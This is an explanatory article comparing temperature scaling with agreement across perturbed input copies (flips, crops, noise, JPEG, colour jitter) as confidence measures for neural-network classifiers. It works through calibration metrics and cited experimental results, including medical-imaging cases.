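# Agreement across perturbed copies of an input as a confidence measure, compared with temperature scaling

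## Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which output a class and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the class is right. A hospital might use the confidence to decide which scans software can sort alone and which go to a radiologist. Many networks output confidences that do not match how often they are right, and engineers have several ways to correct this after training. Temperature scaling raises or lowers all confidences using one number fitted on labelled examples. Another method runs the classifier on several slightly altered copies of the input and uses their agreement, the share that receive the original class, as the confidence.

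Suppose a network that classifies photographs as wolf, husky or fox labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" with a confidence of 0.976. An engineer with a few thousand labelled photographs can check how often the network is right when it is that confident. If it is right only 90% of the time, she can use temperature scaling to lower its confidences, applying the same temperature to every photograph. This lowers the confidence for the husky photograph, but also for every photograph of a real wolf. Alternatively, she can test the husky photograph without labelled data by slightly cropping, brightening or tilting it and running the network on each version. If a third of the versions are classified as "husky", the original answer looks doubtful. But if all of them are classified as "wolf", the agreement is 1 and the test misses the error.

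### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of a network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

```
p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

Here z_k is the logit of class k. Suppose the logits for the husky photograph are 6 for wolf, 2 for husky and 1 for fox. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the probabilities are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.976.

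Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, because a constant added to all of them cancels in the division. It depends mostly on the margin, the difference between the largest and second-largest logits, which is 4 in the example. With only two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). With more classes, it also depends on the remaining logits, which affects how temperature scaling ranks predictions.

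### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Nobody can verify this at every value of p with finite data, so the usual measure groups predictions into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of them, and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

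```
ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|
```

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m and n is the total number of predictions. If 60 of 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. The formula takes the absolute value after averaging over the bin, so overconfidence on one input can cancel out underconfidence on another in the same bin.

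Two other scores work without bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the logarithmic penalty on the probability of the correct class:

```
Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²
NLL   = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i(correct class)
```

In the Brier formula, y_ik is 1 if k is the correct class of input i and 0 otherwise. For the husky photograph, the Brier score is 1.92, close to its maximum of 2, and the NLL is 4.02. If the animal had been a wolf, the same probabilities would have given a Brier score of 0.001 and an NLL of 0.02. Averaged over many inputs, both scores are best when the classifier predicts the true probabilities of the classes given the input. A classifier can therefore score worse because its probabilities don't match frequencies, which ECE also measures, or because it fails to separate easy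 inputs from hard ones, which ECE doesn't measure.

The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration can improve while AUROC stays the same or falls. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports such a fall for histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. This leaves perhaps ten distinct values, and predictions that share a value can no longer be ranked against each other.

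### Right on average, uninformative about one input

If a classifier is right on 80% of inputs and its confidence is always 0.8, its ECE is zero, because all predictions land in one bin where accuracy and confidence are equal. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) gives the more extreme example of a model that outputs the overall frequency of each class whatever the input, which also has zero ECE.

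The same classifier, assumed to have two classes for simplicity, could instead use two scores. On half of the inputs the score is 0.98 and 98% of the answers are right; on the other half it is 0.62 and 62% are right. Overall accuracy is still 80% and the ECE is still zero, but the AUROC rises to 0.78 and the Brier score improves from 0.32 to 0.26. Someone who can check only half of the answers by hand can now pick the half with more errors.

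Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study this use, in which a classifier answers only when its score is above a threshold. They compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts its correct predictions first. At 80% overall accuracy, the ideal classifier makes no errors until it has answered 80% of the inputs. With the constant score, a classifier is right on 80% of the inputs it answers, however few.

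Nearly constant confidence scores occur in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a test in which one fitted temperature cut ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002, almost perfect calibration by that standard measure, although the signal it rescaled hardly varied between images. In very low light, the same temperature raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756, and the nearly constant score could not be used to detect the drop in accuracy.

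Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) point out in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-Based Explanations* that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and cannot be evaluated for a single sample. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it has no frequency of correctness to compare with its confidence. One can still split the groups more finely and check whether the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

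A classifier can be much more overconfident on some inputs than on others with a similar largest logit. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, Zhan and Shen (2026) examined image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, on test images whose largest logit was between 10 and 11. They split these images in half by the gap between the two largest probabilities. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 18.1 percentage points in the half with the smaller gap and by 4.3 in the other half. A correction based only on the largest logit cannot distinguish the two halves. Instance-level reliability, in a testable sense, means finding a signal that can.

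### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling comes after training and leaves the network's weights alone. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

```
p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. For the husky photograph, T = 2 turns the logits 6, 2 and 1 into 3, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities become 0.821, 0.111 and 0.067, so the confidence in "wolf" falls from 0.976 to 0.821. At T = 10 the confidence would be 0.44, and as T grows further all three probabilities approach one third. Temperatures below 1 push the largest probability towards 1.

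Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and so do taking exponentials and dividing by the denominator all classes share. "Wolf" therefore stays on top at every temperature, and the classifier's accuracy does not change. More general methods lack this guarantee. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the list of logits by a full matrix and adds an offset to each class, which can move another class to the top. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that temperature scaling is the only linear method of this kind that always preserves the predicted class. They also show that it works equally well on the logarithms of the probabilities, which helps when a supplier publishes a model's probabilities but not its logits.

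To choose T, one needs a validation set, labelled examples that the network did not see in training. The network runs once on each example and the logits go into a file. A search routine then looks for the T with the lowest NLL on these examples. The loss of one example is

```
loss(T) = −z_correct / T + log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Fitting the temperature balances the loss on correct predictions against the loss on wrong ones. Suppose the logits are 6 for wolf, 2 for husky and 1 for a third class. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of wolf, which adds 0.17 to the loss if the animal is a wolf. If it is a husky, the same change reduces the loss by 1.83. In a validation set where every photograph had these logits and every error was a husky, T = 2 would give a lower average loss than T = 1 if more than 8.6% of the predictions were wrong. Logits vary in real validation sets, and the fitted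 temperature minimizes the average loss over the whole set.

The best temperature is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in 1/T, so a search cannot get stuck at a false minimum, and that the best value is unique if the validation set contains at least one error. At that value, the validation loss equals the loss expected if the scaled probabilities were true. Guo and colleagues found the optimum in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second, and the widely used software library scikit-learn now includes the method.

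If the classifier gets every validation example right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, so temperature scaling pushes every confidence to 1. This is correct if the classifier is never wrong, but more often the validation set was too small to contain an error, and temperature scaling makes overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard, although this also prevents temperature scaling from correcting underconfident networks.

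Clarté and colleagues choose T so that the mean confidence on the validation set equals the accuracy there, instead of minimizing NLL. On eight combinations of image dataset and network, the two rules gave similar temperatures and similar ECE. For a ResNet-56 (a convolutional network with 56 layers) on CIFAR-100, the NLL rule gave T = 1.73 and the matching rule T = 1.79, and ECE fell from 14% to 2.6% and 2.2% respectively. The Brier score fell much less, from 41% to 38% under either rule. Temperature scaling had removed most of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and the remaining Brier score depended largely on how well the network separates its inputs.

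### The ranking of predictions barely moves

Suppose a network outputs "wolf" with confidence 0.976 for the husky and 0.95 for a real wolf. Applying the same temperature T above 1 to both lowers both confidences but usually leaves the husky's higher. With two classes, the order cannot change, because confidence depends only on the margin between the logits divided by T, and dividing both margins by the same T keeps the larger one larger.

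With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which input A has the logits −2, −3 and −3, and input B has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.576 for A and 0.512 for B, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428. The order flips because A has two competing classes at a moderate distance, while B has one very close and one distant. A higher temperature reduces the difference between near and distant classes, so the number of serious competitors matters more. According to the same paper, such reversals are very rare in practice.

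Rabanser and Papernot reach a similar conclusion from a broader analysis. They split the gap between a real classifier's ranking of inputs and the ideal ranking into several parts, including label noise, network limits and ranking errors. Calibration methods that apply one increasing function to the confidence have little effect on the ranking errors, and in their experiments temperature scaling improved calibration without improving the ranking. They also cite earlier studies that disagree. One found that temperature scaling can help a classifier decide when to abstain, and another found that calibration can hurt. One would expect small changes in both directions if a few pairs of inputs swap places in the ranking.

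Temperature scaling has small measured effects on how predictions rank by confidence. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, computed a score that summarises accuracy as the least confident predictions are discarded. The score fell from 93.96 to 93.62 after temperature scaling. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) covers language models that answer yes or no to whether one thing directly causes another. For Gemma-31B, higher temperatures lowered both ECE and the Brier score, while AUROC stayed nearly the same. Wrong "yes" answers with a large margin still ranked above many correct answers.

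### From the 2017 results to current models

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used such a factor to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. It has been popular since 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared it with five other methods and with no correction on image and text classifiers. A single temperature cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.48% to 1.86%. Matrix scaling, which had thousands of parameters to fit on 5,000 examples, raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling had a smaller advantage on text. It reduced ECE on a collection of newsgroup posts from 8.02% to 4.11%, and histogram binning did slightly better.

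The networks of 2017 were overconfident, and Guo and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how training proceeds. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images rose over this phase while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Larger networks and weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep weights small) were associated with more overconfidence, though the team did not claim to have shown a cause.

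Newer image models are often underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which were trained on very large image collections, with older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were right more often than their confidences implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. It can correct general underconfidence as well as overconfidence because T can be below or above 1. However, it had little effect on the older Swin Transformer, and more flexible methods did better on all the models. The benefits of calibration shrank or reversed when the images differed strongly from the validation set.

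A single temperature now looks clearly inadequate for some networks. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, tested five architectures on three standard image datasets. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, only from 10.79% to 9.43% on CIFAR-100, but from 5.77% to 3.28% on ImageNet. In Zhan and Shen's tests, it reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 11.77% to 4.44%. Both remaining ECEs on CIFAR-100 are several times the 1.26% reported in 2017. The networks and training recipes differ, so these figures do not show that temperature scaling has become steadily less effective. Even within the experiments of Clarté and colleagues, the ECE remaining on CIFAR-100 ranged from 1.7% to 5.3%.

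A single temperature can remove most of a network's overconfidence if confidence is too high by a similar degree at every level. In the networks that Chakraborty and colleagues examined, the gaps between confidence and accuracy were largest among the least confident predictions, and a temperature high enough to close them would have overcorrected the rest. Zhan and Shen likewise found that their network remained overconfident after scaling at confidences between about 0.5 and 0.9.

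### A temperature for each input

An obvious response is to let the temperature vary with the input. Joy and colleagues first consider how temperature affects the NLL of a single labelled example. The loss falls as T approaches 0 if the prediction is correct, but a high temperature is better if it is wrong, because it moves probability from the wrong class to the right one. A network that predicts good temperatures must therefore predict, at least roughly, which answers are wrong.

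Their method sets a temperature for each input in two stages. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns what the classifier's internal features typically look like for each class, and assigns every input a likelihood under each class. A second small network converts these likelihoods into a temperature. Both networks learn from held-out examples, whose labels show where the classifier errs. On CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet, ECE was 5.76% without correction, 3.76% with one temperature and 2.95% with a temperature per input. On the ResNet-50, one temperature had slightly lowered the score for discarding doubtful predictions. A temperature per input brought it back to 94.03, about where it had started, so the method improved ranking only slightly over the unscaled network.

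Chakraborty and colleagues use a much simpler rule with two fitted numbers, a and b:

```
T(x) = a · (1 − q(x)) + b
```

Here q(x) is the share of validation examples whose confidence is no higher than that of input x. Both numbers are positive, so the least confident predictions get the highest temperature. For the ViT-B on CIFAR-100, this reduced ECE to 2.26%, compared with 9.43% for a single temperature. Replacing the straight line with up to 10 segments improved ECE by at most another 0.02 points. Because q(x) is computed from the confidence, two inputs with the same confidence always receive the same temperature. The rule makes confidence match accuracy more closely, but it adds no evidence about whether a particular prediction is correct.

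Making temperature scaling more flexible does not always improve calibration much. In Zhan and Shen's experiments, a network trained on 5,000 labelled examples to predict a temperature from each input's logits had a calibration error of 4.32% on CIFAR-100, barely below the 4.44% of a single temperature. On ImageNet, with 25,000 examples, the network's error was 3.92%. Their own method replaces division by T with a flexible increasing function, which preserves the order of the classes, and selects that function based on the input's two largest probabilities. Its error was 1.89% on CIFAR-100 and 0.39% on ImageNet.

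They also ran a version in which every input shared the same curve, and it brought CIFAR-100 down to 2.46%. Most of the improvement over a single temperature therefore came from the shape of the correction, and about 0.6 points came from adapting it to the input. All these methods are fitted to labelled examples, and the more flexible ones generally need more examples than a single temperature does. None of the methods can show whether a small change to the photograph would have changed the answer, because they use only one run of the classifier on the unaltered input.

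Using agreement across perturbed copies of an input as a confidence measure comes from test-time augmentation, the practice of running a classifier on several cropped, flipped or otherwise altered versions of an image and averaging the outputs to improve accuracy. From about 2018, researchers, many in medical imaging, began using disagreement among those outputs to measure uncertainty about the individual image.

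## Making perturbed copies that keep the answer the same

Making a perturbed copy takes an input, a kind of change and a strength, such as a photograph, a rotation and an angle of five degrees. An engineer who wants several copies can apply a fixed list of changes or draw them at random from a range. Either way, the right answer for the copy must be the same as for the original. With x for the input, t for the change and y for the right answer, the condition is

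```
y(t(x)) = y(x)
```

If a tight crop of a wolf photograph leaves only the trees behind the animal, the network should no longer predict "wolf" for that copy. The resulting drop in agreement lowers the confidence assigned to a correct prediction for the original photograph.

Nobody can check directly whether a change to a new photograph keeps the right answer the same, because that answer is unknown, so the engineer has to know which changes are harmless for her kind of data. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018), Bahat and Shakhnarovich proposed "natural" changes, which realistic imaging conditions could produce without altering what the picture shows. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020), they explain that the ideal test of a prediction would use many photographs of the same scene, taken in different light and from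 different angles. Altered copies are a substitute for these missing photographs. For text, paraphrases serve the same purpose.

### Flips and crops

Flips and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees move pixels without changing their values, so they cannot blur the image or leave artefacts. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses two flips and three such rotations for a network that marks vessels in medical images, since orientation does not affect whether something is a vessel.

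Photographs of animals and houses have a right way up, so fewer of these changes are harmless to them. In their 2020 paper, Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested one change at a time, ranking the predictions for the original images by the confidence on a single altered copy of each. They scored the rankings from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (ideal). On CIFAR-100, ranking by confidence scored 85.8 with the original images and 85.3 with their mirror images. On SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, mirroring lowered the score from 68.1 to 38.6, because most mirrored digits are no longer proper digits. Vertical flips worsened the ranking on both datasets. Swapping colour channels lowered the score by 22 points on CIFAR-100 but by less than one point on SVHN, where colour doesn't affect which digit is shown.

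Cropping an image can change which label fits it or remove information needed to identify the object. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, averaged predictions over 30 versions of each image, combining flips, five crop positions and zooms of 0%, 4% and 10%. This raised the accuracy of all four networks they tested on ImageNet, but for a ResNet-18, a little over a third of the answers that changed were wrong. Some crops of a palace showed mostly its dome, and "dome" is a separate ImageNet class. Zooming in made leatherback turtles harder to distinguish from terrapins, which differ from them in size. A training procedure that chose the weight of each version excluded the 10% zoom for every network on ImageNet.

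Whether a crop is harmful can depend on the class. In a flower dataset, crops helped the networks recognise roses, whose petals have a distinctive texture in any part of the picture. Crops made bougainvilleas harder to recognise, because they can cut off the white stamens that identify the flower. If agreement across crops were used as the confidence measure, bougainvilleas would tend to get lower scores than roses even if the network classified the original photographs of both equally well.

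### Colour, noise, blur and compression

Changes to colour and brightness leave shapes in place. In 2018, Bahat and Shakhnarovich detected errors on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, by measuring how far the class probabilities shifted under each of five changes. The error-detection AUROC was 0.809 for mirroring, 0.798 for higher contrast, 0.797 for horizontal blur and 0.787 for gamma correction, a brightness adjustment. Ordinary confidence scored 0.807. Conversion to greyscale reached only 0.708, presumably because it removes information that correct predictions also depend on. Many of the shifts were only weakly correlated, which is a reason to use several kinds of change.

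Noise, blur and compression imitate poor sensors, poor focus and image files saved at reduced quality. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests six mild operations on four datasets. It reports how much each operation changed the pixel values and how often it flipped the prediction, meaning that the copy received a different class from the original. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and OCTMNIST (small retinal scans). The flip rates are averages over four convolutional networks.

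| Operation | CIFAR-10: pixel distance | CIFAR-10: flipped | OCTMNIST: pixel distance | OCTMNIST: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness +10% | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Contrast +10% | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Faint random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

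The pixel distance between a copy and its original is a poor guide to the copy's effect on the network. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression produced half the pixel distance of the brightness change but flipped almost eight times as many predictions. On the retinal scans, noise had one of the smallest pixel distances and the highest flip rate. Matching the pixel distances of two operations therefore does not make them equally strong.

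Image size probably explains some of these differences. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image is only four blocks wide. Compression at the same quality changed 5.1% of predictions on STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide, and 3.2% on a set of landscape and street scenes 150 pixels wide. The same quality setting may therefore degrade thumbnails much more than large photographs.

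### Changes inside the network

One can also alter the network's internal features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of the image. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Consistency Calibration*. Altering the image gave an ECE of 1.1% and an accuracy of 95.25%. Altering the features of any of the first three layers reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

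Checking that the right answer stays the same is harder when the features are changed instead of the input. A person can see that a tilted photograph still shows a husky, but can't check an altered list of features by looking at it, and every later layer processes the altered values. Some methods avoid part of this problem by changing only the features associated with an image's style. Others add noise to the logits, which has much the same effect as temperature scaling.

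### How strong the changes should be

When agreement serves as the confidence, calibration depends on the perturbation strength. At zero strength, every copy is identical to the original, so agreement is 1 for every input and the ECE equals the error rate, or 5% for a network that is right 95% of the time. At very high strength, the copies become unrecognisable and agreement is low even for correct predictions. Somewhere in between, mean agreement matches accuracy. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean agreement and accuracy, so a strength that leaves a large gap guarantees poor calibration.

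Tao and colleagues varied the strength of the perturbations for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using 100 copies of each test image. When they made the copies with the same kinds of random crops and flips used in training, ECE fell below that of the uncorrected network. With mild colour jitter, which randomly changes colours and brightness, ECE also fell below that of temperature scaling. Beyond a jitter strength of 0.1, accuracy dropped and ECE rose sharply. This must be the accuracy of the network's answers for the copies, because altering the copies cannot change its answer for the original image.

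The team computed this curve on the test set, the same labelled images on which they measured ECE. It shows that a good strength existed for this network, but not that an engineer would have found it in advance. She would have to choose the strength on separate labelled images, as she would to fit a temperature, and the ECE on new images would probably be somewhat higher than the lowest point of the curve.

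A perturbation strength that suits one dataset can be wrong for another. Kalita and Singh used the same six operations at the same settings throughout. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mean agreement was 0.912 and accuracy was 0.864, so agreement overestimated accuracy by about 5 percentage points. On the retinal scans, mean agreement was almost the same, at 0.913, but accuracy was only 0.629, so the overestimate was about 28 points.

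### Reusing the changes from training

Tao and colleagues advise making the copies with the same changes used to train the network. Whoever trained the network has already judged that these changes preserve the right answer, and the network has been trained on the resulting images. The training settings also give the engineer a range of strengths for the changes.

Training a network on altered images with their original labels, such as mirrored photographs, teaches it to give both versions the same answer. It may then do so for new photographs too, including those it gets wrong. If the network mistakes a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background, it will probably make the same mistake in the mirror image. Agreement would then be high for both correct and wrong predictions.

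Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) tested this effect directly. They trained two networks of the same design on STL-10, one with mirrored images and one without, then averaged each network's predictions for the original image and its mirror image. On a scale from 0 to 100, averaging improved the ranking of predictions by 1.39 points for the network trained without mirrored images, but by only 0.25 points for the one trained with them. With more than 30 changes, the gains were 1.84 and 1.28 points, respectively. Training on a change weakened its value as a test, and using many other changes recovered most of the difference. The comparison covers only one network of each kind and concerns averaged predictions, but agreement depends on the same differences between copies.

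The results of Tao and colleagues fit this explanation. Their network had trained on crops and flips, and copies made with these changes did not do as well as temperature scaling. Colour jitter, which the network had not trained on, did better as long as it stayed mild. Shanmugam and colleagues also found that useful changes need not come from training. Their networks had trained only on flips and crops, but the weights fitted to 128 altered versions of each image favoured blurred versions as well as crops. An engineer might therefore start with the changes used in training and add a few mild new ones, checking that these do not cause too many errors.

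### When harmless changes break a network

In medical imaging, a change that would not alter a pathologist's diagnosis can still make a network misclassify the image. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four classifiers, from logistic regression to a ResNet-18, on images of colorectal tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The changes included flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, slight crops, blur, and moderate shifts in brightness and contrast. Averaging predictions over 50 copies of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The largest loss was 31.6 points, from 87.0% to 55.4%, for the ResNet-18 on colorectal tissue. Three of the losses were 0.6 points or smaller. Accuracy rose only for the ResNet-18 on skin lesions, by 1.6 points.

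The conditions were unfavourable. The images measured only 28 by 28 pixels, so a 15-degree rotation changes a large share of the pixel values. Medeiros had also trained the classifiers only on unaltered images, so they had never learned to handle rotated or blurred ones. The two convolutional networks in the study used batch normalisation, which rescales features with means and variances stored during training. Altered images produce features with different means and variances, and the mismatch carries through to later layers.

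Medeiros considers this mismatch the main cause, but it cannot be the only cause. The logistic regression and a simple two-layer network had no batch normalisation, and on blood cells they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points, not much less than the ResNet-18's 10.0. Medeiros also recomputed the stored values from altered images. With ten copies plus the original, this reduced the ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 to 1.3 points. On tissue images, recomputing the values lowered accuracy.

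To see whether more copies would have helped, one can split the averaged prediction into three parts:

```
average over N copies = original prediction + systematic shift + random part
```

The random part depends on which copies are drawn. Its typical size is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of copies, so going from one copy to 50 makes it about seven times smaller. The systematic shift, or bias, is the same for any number of copies. If accuracy had fallen because of sampling noise, 50 copies should have restored most of the lost accuracy.

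The ResNet-18's accuracy on tissue images was about 43 points lower with a single altered copy and 31.6 points lower with 50. Averaging recovered about a quarter of the loss, so most of it came from bias. The loss cannot come from how the copies were combined, because a single copy involves no combining, and majority voting gave similar accuracy to averaging in the tests with 25 copies. According to Medeiros's abstract, the damage grows with more copies, but the detailed results for the convolutional networks show a sharp initial drop followed by this partial recovery.

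Medeiros did not report agreement with the original prediction, but the accuracies limit how high it could have been. The ResNet-18 classified 87% of the unaltered tissue images correctly. If one altered copy lowers accuracy by 43 points, at least 43% of the images went from right to wrong, which is about half of those first classified correctly. Mean agreement among the correct predictions was therefore about 0.5 at most, and an engineer using it as a confidence would have distrusted many correct answers. Averaging the predictions raised calibration error (ECE) from 0.011 to 0.136 for a small convolutional network on blood cells, but lowered it from 0.196 to 0.039 for the ResNet-18 on skin lesions.

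Milder changes lowered accuracy less. On blood cell images, the ResNet-18 reached 95.7% accuracy on unaltered images. With 25 copies, it reached 90.1% when Medeiros changed only brightness, contrast and blur, 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both together. Medeiros also recommends including the original image in the average, which helped considerably when there were few copies. Including it would not make agreement a better confidence measure, because the original always agrees with itself and counting it only raises every score.

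### Checks that need no labels

An engineer can find some of these problems with unlabelled images alone. The simplest check is whether an operation changes the image at all. In the audit by Kalita and Singh, the 2-degree rotation left every retinal scan unchanged. Their program gave each pixel of the rotated image the value of the nearest pixel in the original. In an image 28 pixels wide, a 2-degree rotation moves even the outermost pixels by less than half a pixel horizontally or vertically, so every pixel keeps its original value. In a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels wide, the outermost pixels move slightly more than half a pixel, so the rotation takes effect.

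If an operation leaves the input unchanged, the model's answer on the copy always matches its answer on the original, which inflates the agreement score. Average agreement on the retinal scans across the four convolutional networks was 0.923 with all six operations and would have been 0.907 without the rotation.

The engineer can next check how often each operation flips the prediction. A rate near zero means that the operation is of little use for telling inputs apart, and a very high rate suggests that it is too strong or that the network cannot process the altered images. If most of the flipped copies end up in one or two classes, the operation is probably causing a systematic shift like the one on the tissue images. The engineer needs labels to find out whether the flips fall on wrong predictions.

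The operations are worth reporting separately because conclusions can depend on which ones are in the set. Kalita and Singh ranked their networks by a score that combines agreement with the change in confidence. They compared the ranking from all six operations with rankings from fewer, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.44 for a single operation and 0.68 for three.

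Average agreement can also help in choosing between models. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made ten altered copies of each test example and recorded the share that the model assigned to the most common class. Across more than 3,000 image and text models, those with a higher average share tended to be more accurate on data from new sources. But this measure compares the copies only with each other. If the original prediction is correct and an operation changes the prediction for every copy to the same wrong class, the share is 1, while agreement with the original prediction is 0.

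Finally, someone has to check that the right answer is still the same for the altered copies. Kalita and Singh used a vision-language model, which classified 360 altered images and 60 unaltered ones without seeing their labels and assigned all 420 to their original class. This is good evidence that the operations as a whole preserve the answer, but it covers only 20 images for each operation and dataset. Even if an operation changed the right answer in 14% of images, a sample of 20 would include none of those images about one time in twenty. The check also left out the retinal scans, where faint noise had changed 21.9% of the predictions.

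## Turning the copies' predictions into a confidence score

Running a network on 20 perturbed copies of a photograph produces 20 lists of class probabilities. A confidence score reduces these lists to one number. Common scoring methods can rank two photographs in opposite orders, because some measure how often the predicted class changes and others measure how much probability it receives.

### Four summaries

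Let c be the class that the network predicts for the original photograph, c_n the class it predicts for copy n, and p_nk the probability it gives class k on that copy. With N copies, the four main summaries are

```
agreement             A   = (1/N) Σ_n [c_n = c]
averaged prediction   p̄_k = (1/N) Σ_n p_nk
entropy of average    H   = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k
variance              V   = (1/N) Σ_n (p_nc − p̄_c)²
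```

The square bracket equals 1 if the copy receives the original class and 0 if it doesn't. The averaged prediction contains a probability for each class, and the one for class c can serve as the confidence. Entropy measures how widely the averaged prediction spreads over the classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and, with natural logarithms, 1.10 if three classes share it equally. Variance measures how much the original class's probability varies from copy to copy, and lies between 0 and 0.25. High entropy or variance means low confidence.

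The next table contains made-up probabilities for five copies each of two photographs. The network labels both originals "wolf".

| Copy | A: wolf | A: husky | A: fox | B: wolf | B: husky | B: fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
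| 5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The formulas give these results:

| Summary | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Averaged probability of "wolf" | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 0.0003 | 0.174 |

The network labels every copy of photograph A "wolf", so agreement is perfect, yet the average probability of "wolf" is only 0.43 because the network splits its probability between wolf and husky in the same way each time. On photograph B, it gives one class a probability near 1 on every copy, but the class changes between copies. Agreement and variance therefore rank A as the safer prediction, while the averaged probability and the entropy favour B.

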